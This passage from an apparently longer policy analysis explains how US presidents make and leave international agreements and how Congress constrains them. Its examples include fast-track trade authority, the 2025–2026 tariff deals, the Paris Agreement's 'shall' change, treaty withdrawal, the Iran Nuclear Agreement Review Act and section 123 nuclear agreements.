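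The 2015 law also kept a simpler route for agreements that only cut tariffs. The President could proclaim cuts of up to half in many tariffs, with notice to Congress but no vote. President Trump did so under agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020.

Support for renewing fast-track authority shrank after the 1980s, as the final votes in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) show.

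| Measure | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Act of 1974 | 323–36 | 72–4 | Created fast track |
| Trade Agreements Act of 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 | Extended it |
| Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 | 386–1 | 96–0 | Covered agreements with Israel and Canada |
| Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 | 376–45 | 85–11 | Covered NAFTA and, after an extension, the agreements that created the World Trade Organization |
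| Renewal bill, 1998 | 180–243 | No vote | Failed |
| Trade Act of 2002 | 215–212 | 64–34 | Covered 11 free trade agreements |
| Trade promotion authority, 2015 | 218–208 | 60–38 | Covered the USMCA; expired July 2021 |

The early margins overstate support for fast track itself, because those laws contained many other trade measures. Even so, the procedure passed almost without opposition in 1984 and by three votes in 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described the 2002 renewal as a "pitched battle" over labour and environmental standards and guarantees that both parties in Congress would have a role in trade policy.

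### How Congress used its power inside the bargain

The first big fight in Congress over these standards concerned NAFTA. The 1988 law allowed fast track to run for two more years, to 1993, unless either house objected. Opponents tried to stop the extension in May 1991, shortly before the NAFTA talks opened, and lost by 192 to 231 in the House and 36 to 59 in the Senate. On the day of its vote, the House also passed a resolution, by 329 to 85, emphasising that Congress could suspend fast track if the administration did not secure adequate protection for workers, industries and the environment.

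President George H. W. Bush signed NAFTA in December 1992, a month before leaving office. Bill Clinton had supported it during his campaign on condition that Canada and Mexico accepted further agreements on labour and the environment. His administration negotiated these side agreements in 1993. They left the signed text unchanged and set up commissions to examine complaints that a country was failing to enforce its own laws. The House approved NAFTA that November by 234 to 200, and the Senate by 61 to 38. Most House Democrats still voted no, 156 against 102. But the bill would have failed if 17 supporters had switched sides, and the side agreements plausibly mattered to that many.

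Fast track lapsed in 1994, after Congress had used it to consider the agreements that created the World Trade Organization. A 1998 bill to revive it failed by 63 votes in the House. The United States had invited Chile to join NAFTA in 1994, but the two countries did not sign a trade agreement until 2003, after Congress had renewed fast track. Congress approved an agreement with Jordan during the lapse, by voice vote in both houses in 2001, but Jordan's economy is so small that few American industries had reason to object.

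#### Colombia, 2008

The trade agreement with Colombia shows how easily one chamber of Congress can withdraw its promise of a vote. The United States and Colombia signed it in November 2006, and Democrats took control of Congress two months later. Their leaders objected to violence against Colombian trade unionists and asked for more time. President George W. Bush sent the bill to Congress anyway in April 2008, expecting fast track to force a vote. On 10 April the House voted 224 to 195 to exempt the bill from the fast-track timetable, and Congress took no further action on it that session.

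Congress approved the agreement with Colombia in October 2011, by 262 to 167 in the House and 66 to 33 in the Senate. Colombia had waited almost five years for a vote that was supposed to take at most 90 days in session. Before the vote, the Obama administration had negotiated a plan with Colombia to protect labour rights.

#### The Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2015 to 2017

Congress renewed fast track in 2015 largely to make possible the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries around the Pacific. The renewal nearly failed. On 12 June the House approved the fast-track provisions by 219 to 211 but rejected a linked programme of help for workers who lose their jobs to trade, by 126 to 302, and the rules for that vote required both parts to pass. House leaders then moved the fast-track provisions into an unrelated bill, which Congress passed.

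The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership on 4 February 2016. President Obama never submitted it to Congress, because Republican leaders told him it lacked the votes and because both main candidates to succeed him opposed it. In January 2017 the Trump administration told the other 11 countries that the United States would not ratify. They made limited changes to the text and signed a version without the United States. Fast track guarantees a prompt vote after the President submits an agreement, but it does not set a deadline for submission or ensure majority support.

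#### The USMCA, 2019

The United States, Mexico and Canada signed the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the replacement for NAFTA, on 30 November 2018, weeks after Democrats had won the House. During 2019 a group of House Democrats negotiated changes with the Trump administration, which then took them back to Canada and Mexico. The three governments signed an amended version in December. It created a fast process for complaints about labour rights at individual factories, stopped a country from blocking the panel that would hear a dispute, and dropped a promise of ten years' protection from competition for some costly drugs. The House approved the result by 385 to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10.

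Trump could have submitted the original text and started the deadline for a vote. But Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House in 2019, had also been Speaker in 2008, when the House suspended that deadline for the Colombia agreement. That precedent probably made negotiating with the Democrats look faster. In both cases the opposition controlled the House, a pattern that political scientists have also tested statistically. Although House Democrats could not amend the agreement themselves, they could refuse to vote until the President changed it.

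### Agreements since the authority lapsed

Fast track expired on 1 July 2021, and Congress has not renewed it. Presidents had already been making narrower trade agreements without a congressional vote. In 2019, for example, the first Trump administration concluded a digital trade agreement with Japan on matters such as data flows and source code, without identifying a legal basis. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found 1,225 trade agreements that Congress had not specifically approved.

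After fast-track authority lapsed, agreements made without congressional approval became the main instrument of trade policy. In 2022 President Biden opened talks on an Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which led to agreements on supply chains, clean energy and corruption. The administration submitted none of them to Congress. A 2023 agreement with Japan on minerals for batteries was more contentious. It cut no tariffs, but the Treasury classed it as a "free trade agreement" so that minerals from Japan would count towards an American tax credit for electric cars. Some members of Congress introduced bills to undo this. In July 2025 Congress ended the credit.

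The Biden administration argued that a statute on the US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, already authorised such agreements. The statute gives the Representative "lead responsibility" for trade negotiations but does not expressly mention concluding agreements. Congress also enacted much of the statute in the same laws that created and renewed fast track, and it would be odd for it to require a vote on large trade agreements while granting an unlimited power to make others.

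A separate argument was that an agreement needs no approval if the executive can carry it out under existing law. Members of Congress replied that this confuses the power to carry out an agreement with the power to make one. An agency that tightens a labelling rule can later relax it, but once the President has promised another country to keep the rule, Congress can change it only by breaking the promise or persuading that country to amend the agreement.

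#### The Taiwan law

In June 2023 the Biden administration signed a binding agreement with Taiwan on customs, regulation, services, corruption and small businesses without submitting it to Congress. Eight days later the senior members of both parties on the two trade committees introduced a bill to approve it (VATupdate, *Finance, Ways & Means Committee leaders introduce bill approving Taiwan trade agreement*, 2023). They wanted to establish that the agreement needed Congress's consent, not to stop it. The law states that the President "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress".

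Under the law, any later agreement under the same initiative needs approval by a new statute, and the President must publish the text at least 60 days before concluding the agreement. Certain members can also extend the committees' review of American proposals by up to 15 days.

Biden also argued that letting a few members prolong this review violated Supreme Court precedent on the separation of powers. He did not object to the requirement that Congress approve later agreements. The rules he resisted resemble conditions that Presidents had accepted under fast track, but this time Congress offered no quick vote in exchange.

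The agreement took effect in December 2024. In February 2026 the second Trump administration signed a much broader Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Taiwan. The Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) explains that the new agreement needs approval from Taiwan's legislature. The 2023 law's approval requirement covers agreements under the earlier initiative, so the administration can argue that it does not apply to one negotiated under another name.

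### The tariff deals and the Supreme Court

Trump began his second term by raising tariffs and then offered to lower them for countries that made concessions. For most of these tariffs he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that no President had used for tariffs before. The resulting deals differ in legal force:

- The deal with the United Kingdom, from May 2025, allows 100,000 British cars a year into the United States at a 10 per cent tariff. Both governments recognised in the text that it was not legally binding.
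- The deal with the European Union, from July 2025, set a ceiling of 15 per cent on most European goods. The EU described it as a political agreement without legal force.
- The deal with Cambodia, also from 2025, is a legally binding agreement, according to the US trade office's fact sheet, USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

The Cambodian and Malaysian agreements take effect once each side completes its own legal procedures. In *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground*, the law firm Baker Botts asked whether those procedures would include a vote in Congress. As of March 2026, Congress had played no formal part in negotiating or approving any of the tariff deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026).

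Supporters of the President's authority can argue that Congress has let Presidents raise and lower certain tariffs, so a President may also agree with other governments on how to use that power. The objection is that a President can change a tariff a month after setting it, whereas a binding promise limits later Presidents and Congress. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 mentions "negotiation of an agreement" to restrict imports that threaten national security, though opponents say that negotiating an agreement is not the same as concluding it.

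On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a President "regulate" imports in an emergency, but six justices held that this word does not include the power to tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). They observed that when Congress delegates the power to tax, it does so separately and expressly.

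The Court did not rule on the deals, but its ruling removed much of the threat that had produced them, since other countries had made concessions to escape tariffs that the President had no power to impose. Trump ordered replacement tariffs the same day under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law that created fast track. Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress’s Problem* (2026) reported that Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, after which they expire unless Congress votes to extend them.

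Argentina and the United States removed references to the invalid tariffs from their deal, which Argentina's government needed to do before asking its own Congress to approve it, according to UA.News' *Argentina and the US amended trade deal for ratification*. EU member states gave their deal final approval in June, The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026) reported. The deals probably survived partly because Trump could still impose tariffs under other laws.

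The House had meanwhile changed its rules to help the President avoid a vote on his tariffs. Congress could challenge the emergency declarations behind the tariffs with a resolution that it must consider quickly. In September 2025 the House voted 213 to 211 to block such resolutions until early 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House narrowly backs Trump’s tariff authority*. Another House vote in February 2026 allowed them again. In 2008, by contrast, a majority had changed the rules to stop a President from forcing a vote.

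### What the bargain needs

Fast track gives foreign governments some assurance that Congress will vote promptly on the deal they signed, without rewriting it. Congress has never voted down an agreement submitted under fast track, but that record makes the procedure look more effective than it is, because Presidents do not submit agreements they expect Congress to reject. The procedure also does little to protect an agreement that the House majority wants to change.

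The fast-track bargain depends on a law being in place before the hard bargaining begins, and Congress has struggled to keep one in place. Since the end of 1974, fast track has been unavailable for about 21 of 52 years. Renewal requires Democrats and Republicans to agree on what negotiators should seek. This became harder when trade agreements, which had mostly cut tariffs, began to affect labour and environmental rules, on which the parties wanted opposite things.

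The bargain also needs people who will work for it. Exporters, farmers and retailers can estimate what an agreement is worth to them, and the 1974 law gave them a formal role by creating committees that advise the negotiators. Critics complain that these committees favour business and give member companies access to classified texts. But a contested agreement needs organised supporters when a handful of House votes will decide it. Unions and import-competing firms are organised too, which is why Congress has paired fast track with help for displaced workers. A fast track for AI would need similar groups that expect to gain from an agreement and will lobby for it.

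As with treaties, the consequences of staying out mattered. American companies had built supply chains across North America, and Trump had threatened to leave NAFTA, so they badly wanted the USMCA. By contrast, staying out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership left existing trade largely as it was, and the United States already had trade agreements with six of the other 11 countries.

The tariff deals showed that the bargain also depends on the President needing Congress. LeClercq (2026), a former US trade official, argues in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* that Congress gave up its main influence over negotiations when it let fast track lapse. Renewing fast track alone would not restore that influence, because a President who can raise tariffs under old laws, then lower them in exchange for concessions, has little use for a quick vote on an implementing bill.

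Congress could change that by taking back some of the tariff powers it has delegated. In July 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a bill that would do this and confirm that binding trade agreements need congressional approval (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Two months later Congress instead gave the President more tariff power in a bill on sanctions against Russia (DeLuca, *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but The Legal 500 expects them to fall short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto (*Post-Election Trade Outlook*, 2026).

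## Agreements made without a vote

A President who expects to lose a vote in Congress can often choose a form of agreement that doesn't require one. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) says that the treaty process has been "dying a slow death for decades" and that non-binding instruments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

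### What a President can do alone

A sole executive agreement is safest on matters that belong to the President alone, but its outer limit is unclear. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the orders that carried out the agreement ending the Iranian hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. The orders moved Americans' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. Presidents have sometimes claimed wider authority under the general grant of "executive power". According to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, if that grant covers international agreements, it is hard to find any limit except those that bind the whole government.

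A President can also base an agreement on an earlier treaty. The new agreement must stay within the treaty's intent, scope and subject, as the encyclopedia entry *Executive Agreements* explains, and if it does, it has the same legal force as the treaty. This limit is hard to apply to a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, because governments keep the wording vague to attract as many members as possible. Presidents also rely on existing statutes, promising only what the law already lets their agencies do. Members of Congress have disputed the use of this practice in trade.

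Non-binding instruments, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, can cover any subject, but a later President can drop them without breaking international law. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists reasons for negotiators to insist on a binding agreement: a state that breaks one may damage its reputation and face retaliation, domestic courts may enforce it, and signing it signals serious intent.

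### How the Senate shaped the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 combines all of these methods. It is a treaty in international law, but it does not oblige any country to meet its emissions target, and President Obama accepted it without a vote in Congress.

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, argues that the Senate's expected refusal produced this design. Opposition in Congress had been stable since the Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997, so Obama could not count on 67 votes. The administration could join without the Senate only if the agreement gave the United States no substantial new legal obligations. It therefore proposed pledge and review, in which each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress under international rules. The system also addressed the old complaint that China and India had no commitments,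 because the targets of rich and poor countries would have the same legal status.

Obama first tried this at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. As the talks were collapsing, he agreed on a 12-paragraph text with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, but the full conference refused to adopt it. Many governments thought it unfair and too weak, and resented that five countries had drafted it in private. They also remembered that the United States had shaped the Kyoto Protocol and then abandoned it.

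Milkoreit attributes the different result in Paris to three changes that the administration made in the next six years:

- It won China's support, which the two governments made public in a joint announcement in November 2014.
- It worked out how countries would report on their pledges and review them, to persuade others that voluntary targets could work.
- It regulated emissions from cars and proposed limits for power plants, to show that it could cut emissions without Congress.

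American negotiators also used Congress as Schelling would have advised, telling other governments that pledge and review was the only deal possible.

The Senate cannot be the whole explanation, since its opposition was the same in 2009 and 2015. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky notes in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) that China and India had also rejected targets with the same legal status as Kyoto's. Even an administration with 67 supportive senators might therefore have secured only voluntary targets. The Senate's influence is easier to see in the agreement's detailed wording.

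The European Union wanted a duty to "implement" national pledges, which is weaker than a duty to achieve them because a country could take every promised step and still miss its target. The United States refused even that but supported strict reporting rules. In October 2015 the State Department assured Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding targets. A month later Secretary of State John Kerry said that the agreement would "definitely not be a treaty". President François Hollande of France replied that there would be no accord without a legally binding deal. Bodansky (2015) reported this exchange during the talks.

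The final text gave each of them part of what they wanted. Bodansky identifies three grounds on which a President, acting alone, could accept a binding provision: it was procedural, it repeated a duty that the Senate had approved in the 1992 climate convention, or it matched existing American law. The table applies these grounds to the main provisions.

| Provision | Verb | Effect | Why it needed no new vote |
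|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a national pledge every five years | "shall" | Binding | Procedural |
| Report emissions and progress on the pledge | "shall" | Binding | Procedural |
| Pursue domestic measures, aiming to meet the pledge | "shall" | Binding, but with no duty to meet the pledge | The convention already required domestic measures |
| Give money to developing countries | "shall" | Binding, "in continuation of" existing duties | The convention already required it |
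| Adopt economy-wide emission cuts, for developed countries | "should" | Recommendation | Created no duty |

### One word in Article 4.4

One verb nearly changed the outcome in the last row of the table. On 12 December the French hosts released what they called the final draft, which said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide emission cuts, while developing countries "should" continue their own efforts. Kerry told the French that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed "shall".

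The reason was constitutional, as the law professor Marty Lederman explained the next day in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (2015). "Shall" would have created a duty that the American delegation apparently thought needed approval by two-thirds of the Senate or by both houses. Lederman added that the need for a vote depends on whether any single provision imposes such a duty, not on whether the agreement as a whole is binding.

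The French feared that reopening the text would encourage India and others to seek changes too. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, reported from the conference hall on the hurried talks that followed, including one between Kerry and China's chief negotiator, Xie Zhenhua. A clerk then read out the change from "shall" to "should" in a list of typographical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later. American officials said that "shall" had never appeared in earlier drafts and was a clerical error. Malaysia's negotiator, who spoke for a group that wanted stricter duties for rich countries, called "shall" the group's "super red line" and complained that the United States always gets what it wants.

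Some lawyers think the Americans gave up more than the law required. Wirth (2015) argued before the conference that the President could accept binding targets without the Senate or a new statute, because existing environmental law gave him enough authority to carry them out. Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* called the negotiators "excessively conservative". But a binding target would have depended on regulations that courts could stop. In February 2016, two months after the conference, the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, the administration's main limit on emissions from power plants.

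The effect a binding target would have had is uncertain. Bodansky found no definitive evidence that legal form changes what states do. A binding target might have made governments try harder, or it might have led them to stay out or promise less. By the end of the conference, 187 countries had submitted voluntary targets, but together these were too weak to prevent dangerous warming.

### Out, in and out again

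Avoiding a Senate vote saved much time. The United States signed the Paris Agreement on 22 April 2016 and joined that September. The agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Senate did not approve the Kigali Amendment until almost six years after it was adopted.

Joining the Paris Agreement without a vote made American membership less durable. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement lets a member give notice only after three years, and the exit takes effect a year later. The first withdrawal therefore became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on taking office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, according to the dates a UN spokesman gave to 21st Century Chronicle. Trump gave notice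 again a week after returning to office, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Schonhardt notes in *So long, Paris* (2026) that no other country has left twice.

The exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term, but it did not protect the policies behind the American pledge. Obama had made most of them by executive action, which a successor could undo, and Trump reversed them. Milkoreit calls this a "very shaky foundation" for American credibility. Before the Paris conference, testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, had warned other governments not to count on commitments a president made alone.

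Milkoreit calls the first exit an involuntary defection, Putnam's term for a failure to win approval at home. That seems the wrong label for a President who chose to leave, although other governments suffer the same loss either way. The choice is also puzzling because the agreement demanded so little, and Trump could have stayed and submitted a weaker target. Some officials in the first Trump administration apparently favoured doing so, according to Susan Biniaz, the former State Department climate lawyer. They lost, which suggests that mild terms do not protect an agreement that a new President opposed as a candidate.

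### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

The Senate's unanimous approval of the underlying climate convention in 1992 did not make US membership permanent either. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention in a memorandum that covered 66 international organisations (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, 2026). The administration notified the UN on 27 February, and the United States remains a party until the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). It is the first country to announce that it will leave.

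The US stayed in the convention through Trump's first term because of a compromise inside the administration, according to Biniaz in an interview with the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Legal Implications of the US Withdrawal from the UNFCCC*. Some officials wanted to leave both the convention and the Paris Agreement and others wanted to stay in both, so they left only Paris. Biniaz suspects that the administration left the convention too in 2026 partly because Biden had rejoined Paris so quickly. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and Obama and Biden both relied on the convention to join without the Senate, as the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) notes.

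Under international law, a future President could rejoin the convention within 90 days, and Paris 30 days later. American law is less clear. The Senate could approve the convention again by a two-thirds vote, or Congress could authorise membership by statute. Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith argue that the President could instead reuse the Senate's consent from 1992. They point to the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Congress authorised membership of each by statute, and after one President had joined and another had left, a third rejoined under the same law. They argue that a resolution of consent also stays valid until the Senate cancels it. Other experts quoted in Grist's *Trump just took his most dramatic step yet against global climate action* think that withdrawal uses up the consent. No court has decided the question.

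### Who may withdraw

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, called the 2026 withdrawal illegal, arguing that only the Senate can take the country out of a treaty it approved. Early practice gives that view some support. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute, and for most of the next century Presidents left treaties with the authorisation or later approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own authority. Withdrawals by the President alone became normal during the twentieth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

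Those who want a vote on withdrawal compare treaties with statutes. The Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land, and a President cannot repeal a statute alone. Supporters of presidential power reply that this clause only places federal law above state law. They compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a senior official, which a President can often do alone even though the Senate confirmed the appointment. Biniaz adds that the Senate cannot make a President join a treaty, so it is not strange that a President can leave one without its consent. Most scholars of the subject accept unilateral withdrawal if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it.

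In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President has the exclusive power to withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. The opinion concerned the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Congress had required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal, and the Trump administration left without giving it.

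In 2023, Congress passed the first statute to forbid a President from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. The President may withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires at least 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees.

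It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the NATO law. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. Four justices considered it a political question. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the withdrawal. The NATO law would remove Powell's objection. In a 2012 case about passports, the Court also held that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the President's foreign affairs powers.

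Finding someone entitled to sue may be the harder problem. Courts usually require plaintiffs to have been harmed personally, and individual legislators rarely have been when their complaint is that Congress as a whole lost its say. An early version of the NATO law provided for lawsuits on behalf of the House or Senate, but the final text left this out. A company that lost the simpler contracting or export rules that apply to NATO members might have a better claim.

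None of this helped the climate convention. Neither the Senate's resolution of 1992 nor any later statute had limited withdrawal from it.

### Majority rule against the constitutional text

*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) observes that the Constitution specifies only one process for making international agreements. The best-known modern argument over whether other processes can replace it began with NAFTA.

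In 1995 the law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended the approval of NAFTA by statute. They argued that the defeat of the Treaty of Versailles had discredited the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties, and that in the 1940s the President, the House and finally the Senate accepted majority votes in both houses as an equal alternative. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe replied that political practice cannot amend the Constitution, and that the treaty clause protects the states by giving each an equal voice. In 2008 Oona Hathaway went further than Ackerman and Golove and proposed using statutes for almost all agreements. A vote in both houses represents the population better and can change domestic law at the same time, and Hathaway argued that it also gives foreign governments a more reliable promise.

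These defences depend on winning a majority in both houses, so they do not justify the Paris Agreement, which neither house voted on. Its defenders argue that Congress had already consented through the convention and environmental statutes, and that a government must still be able to cooperate with other countries when a third of the Senate is hostile.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, answered that Paris was a treaty in form and substance, with significant and open-ended commitments. A witness before the House Science Committee applied the State Department's eight-factor test and reached a similar conclusion, partly because the agreement affects the whole nation. The witness described economy-wide emission cuts as an obligation, but the change from "shall" to "should" had made them non-binding. Heritage's point about open-ended commitments is stronger, because members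 must submit a new pledge every five years, each more ambitious than the last, and it is hard to argue that senators agreed to that in 1992.

Senators who opposed the Biodiversity Convention in 1994 feared later agreements made without a Senate vote. The Senate can guard against such agreements by attaching a condition to the parent treaty, as it did to cover amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1992 Republican senators asked only for an assurance that a later climate agreement with legally binding targets would come back to the Senate. The Paris negotiators kept to that assurance by leaving binding targets out of the agreement.

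## Laws that require notice, a waiting period or a vote

Congress can respond to international agreements made without its approval by changing the law under which the President acts. It has passed statutes that require the executive to report agreements, wait before carrying them out or seek approval on certain subjects, and statutes that deny funding. Each statute needed either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so most of them give Congress less control than their sponsors wanted.

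Many laws once let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive decision by a vote that never went to the President. The Supreme Court ruled this "legislative veto" unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Many executive agreements had rested on such laws, as the Cato Institute notes, and after the ruling the President often kept the authority without the check. The two houses can still adopt a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature, but its effect is mostly political. They adopted one in June 2026 to limit President Trump's powers in the war with Iran, which CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* called a symbolic rebuke.

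### The steps of a report-and-wait law

Since *Chadha*, Congress has often used a report-and-wait law when it wants a say over agreements that are not treaties. Such a law usually works as follows:

1. The executive sends Congress the text of a deal by a set deadline.
2. A waiting period begins, during which the executive may not carry out the deal, or a specified part of it.
3. Congress can vote on a joint resolution, which goes to the President for signature like a bill.
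4. If the period ends and Congress has passed nothing, a default rule in the law determines whether the deal takes effect.

The Congressional Research Service describes two kinds of default rule. Under some laws, a deal takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. Under others, including fast track, it takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. A President who has just negotiated a deal will almost certainly veto a disapproval resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses to block the deal.

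### The Iran deal of 2015

President Obama treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding and did not plan to submit it to Congress. But he could lift many American sanctions only by using waivers in laws Congress had passed, so Congress could attach conditions to those waivers.

Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a bill to do this, and Obama threatened to veto it. They settled on a version that cut the review from 60 days to 30 and dropped a requirement to certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed treating the deal as a treaty, but senators rejected the idea by 57 votes to 39. They then passed the bill, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 to 1, and the House passed it by 400 to 25.

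The Act requires the President to send Congress any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme within five days of reaching it, whether or not it is legally binding. The President must include all side agreements, a report from the Secretary of State on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and a certification that the deal meets American aims on nuclear weapons. During the 30-day review, the President may not relieve any statutory sanctions. The review lasted 60 days for a deal submitted between 10 July and 7 September, to allow for the summer recess. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, the ban on sanctions relief continues for up to 12 days while the President considers it, and for 10 more after a veto.

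Congress could approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, and the President could relieve sanctions in every case except disapproval. Even a successful disapproval would have stopped only the American sanctions relief, not the agreement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). The Act also did not protect the resolution from unlimited debate in the Senate.

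Obama submitted the deal on 19 July 2015 and promised to veto a disapproval. If everyone voted, 34 senators or 146 members of the House could uphold that veto. By 2 September, 34 senators had announced that they supported the deal, which made its survival almost certain. It was still unclear whether Obama would need to use the veto.

On 10 September 2015 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal, two votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans. Two more attempts over the next week failed by 56 to 42, so the Senate never voted on the resolution itself. The House meanwhile rejected a bill to approve the deal by 162 to 269. Majorities in both houses had recorded their opposition, but the review period ended on 17 September and the United States began easing sanctions the following January.

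The Act required the President to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the deal, and Trump refused to do so in October 2017. Congress then had 60 days to restore the sanctions through a quick procedure, but did nothing. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and restoring the sanctions, a decision on which Congress had no vote.

### How the default rule decides the result

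The table shows how the Iran deal, with 42 supporters in the Senate, would have fared under different rules if all 100 senators had voted and the President had vetoed any disapproval.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Senators the deal needs | Result with 42 supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Deal fails | 67 | Fails |
| Approval by statute, unlimited debate | Deal fails | 60 | Fails |
| Approval by statute, limited debate | Deal fails | 51, or 50 and the Vice President | Fails |
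| Disapproval by statute | Deal stands | 34 | Stands |

A deal under the disapproval rule can survive with even fewer senators if a third of the House supports the President. In the worked example on win-sets, a treaty could be no stricter than 4, the most the 67th most favourable senator would accept. Under a disapproval rule, the limit depends on the 34th most favourable senator. If that senator's ideal point is 5, even a deal at 10, the strictest on the scale, would stand.

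The 42 votes do not show exactly how many senators would have supported the deal under another rule. Some opponents may have found it easier to vote against a deal they knew would survive, and some supporters may have wanted only to spare Obama from having to use his veto. But for the deal to pass as a treaty, 25 of the other 58 senators would have had to change sides.

Corker's critics complained that the Act reversed the Senate's two-thirds rule, which is a fair description of the arithmetic. But Obama would have vetoed a law requiring a treaty vote, and without any law he could have waived sanctions the day after signing. The Act delayed sanctions relief and gave Congress the documents and a public debate.

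### Civil nuclear agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to that country. It sets nine conditions, including international inspections and an American right to refuse the enrichment of material supplied under the agreement. If an agreement meets all nine, it takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days, unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. If the President exempts it from any of them, it needs a joint resolution of approval to take effect.

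Congress has never enacted a disapproval under section 123. The approval rule applied to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and allowed inspections at only some of its sites. President George W. Bush and India's prime minister announced their plan for nuclear cooperation in July 2005. Congress passed a law in 2006 that set conditions for an exemption. A second law, in October 2008, approved the agreement by votes of 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The approval rule gave Congress more than three years of influence over a deal that had broad support.

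Congress is now reviewing a civilian nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. The two governments signed the 30-year agreement on 22 July 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Trump submitted it on 24 August. It can take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

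Critics object that the American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia lets the United States decide later to allow uranium enrichment, which could give Saudi Arabia the expertise to make weapons material. The deal also does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access and is included in most of America's recent nuclear deals. Supporters answer that the safeguards are adequate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Saudi Arabia might otherwise build its programme with China or Russia, as Berliner Zeitung's *Angst vor atomarem Wettrüsten* reported. Senators in both parties have also complained about two secret side letters.

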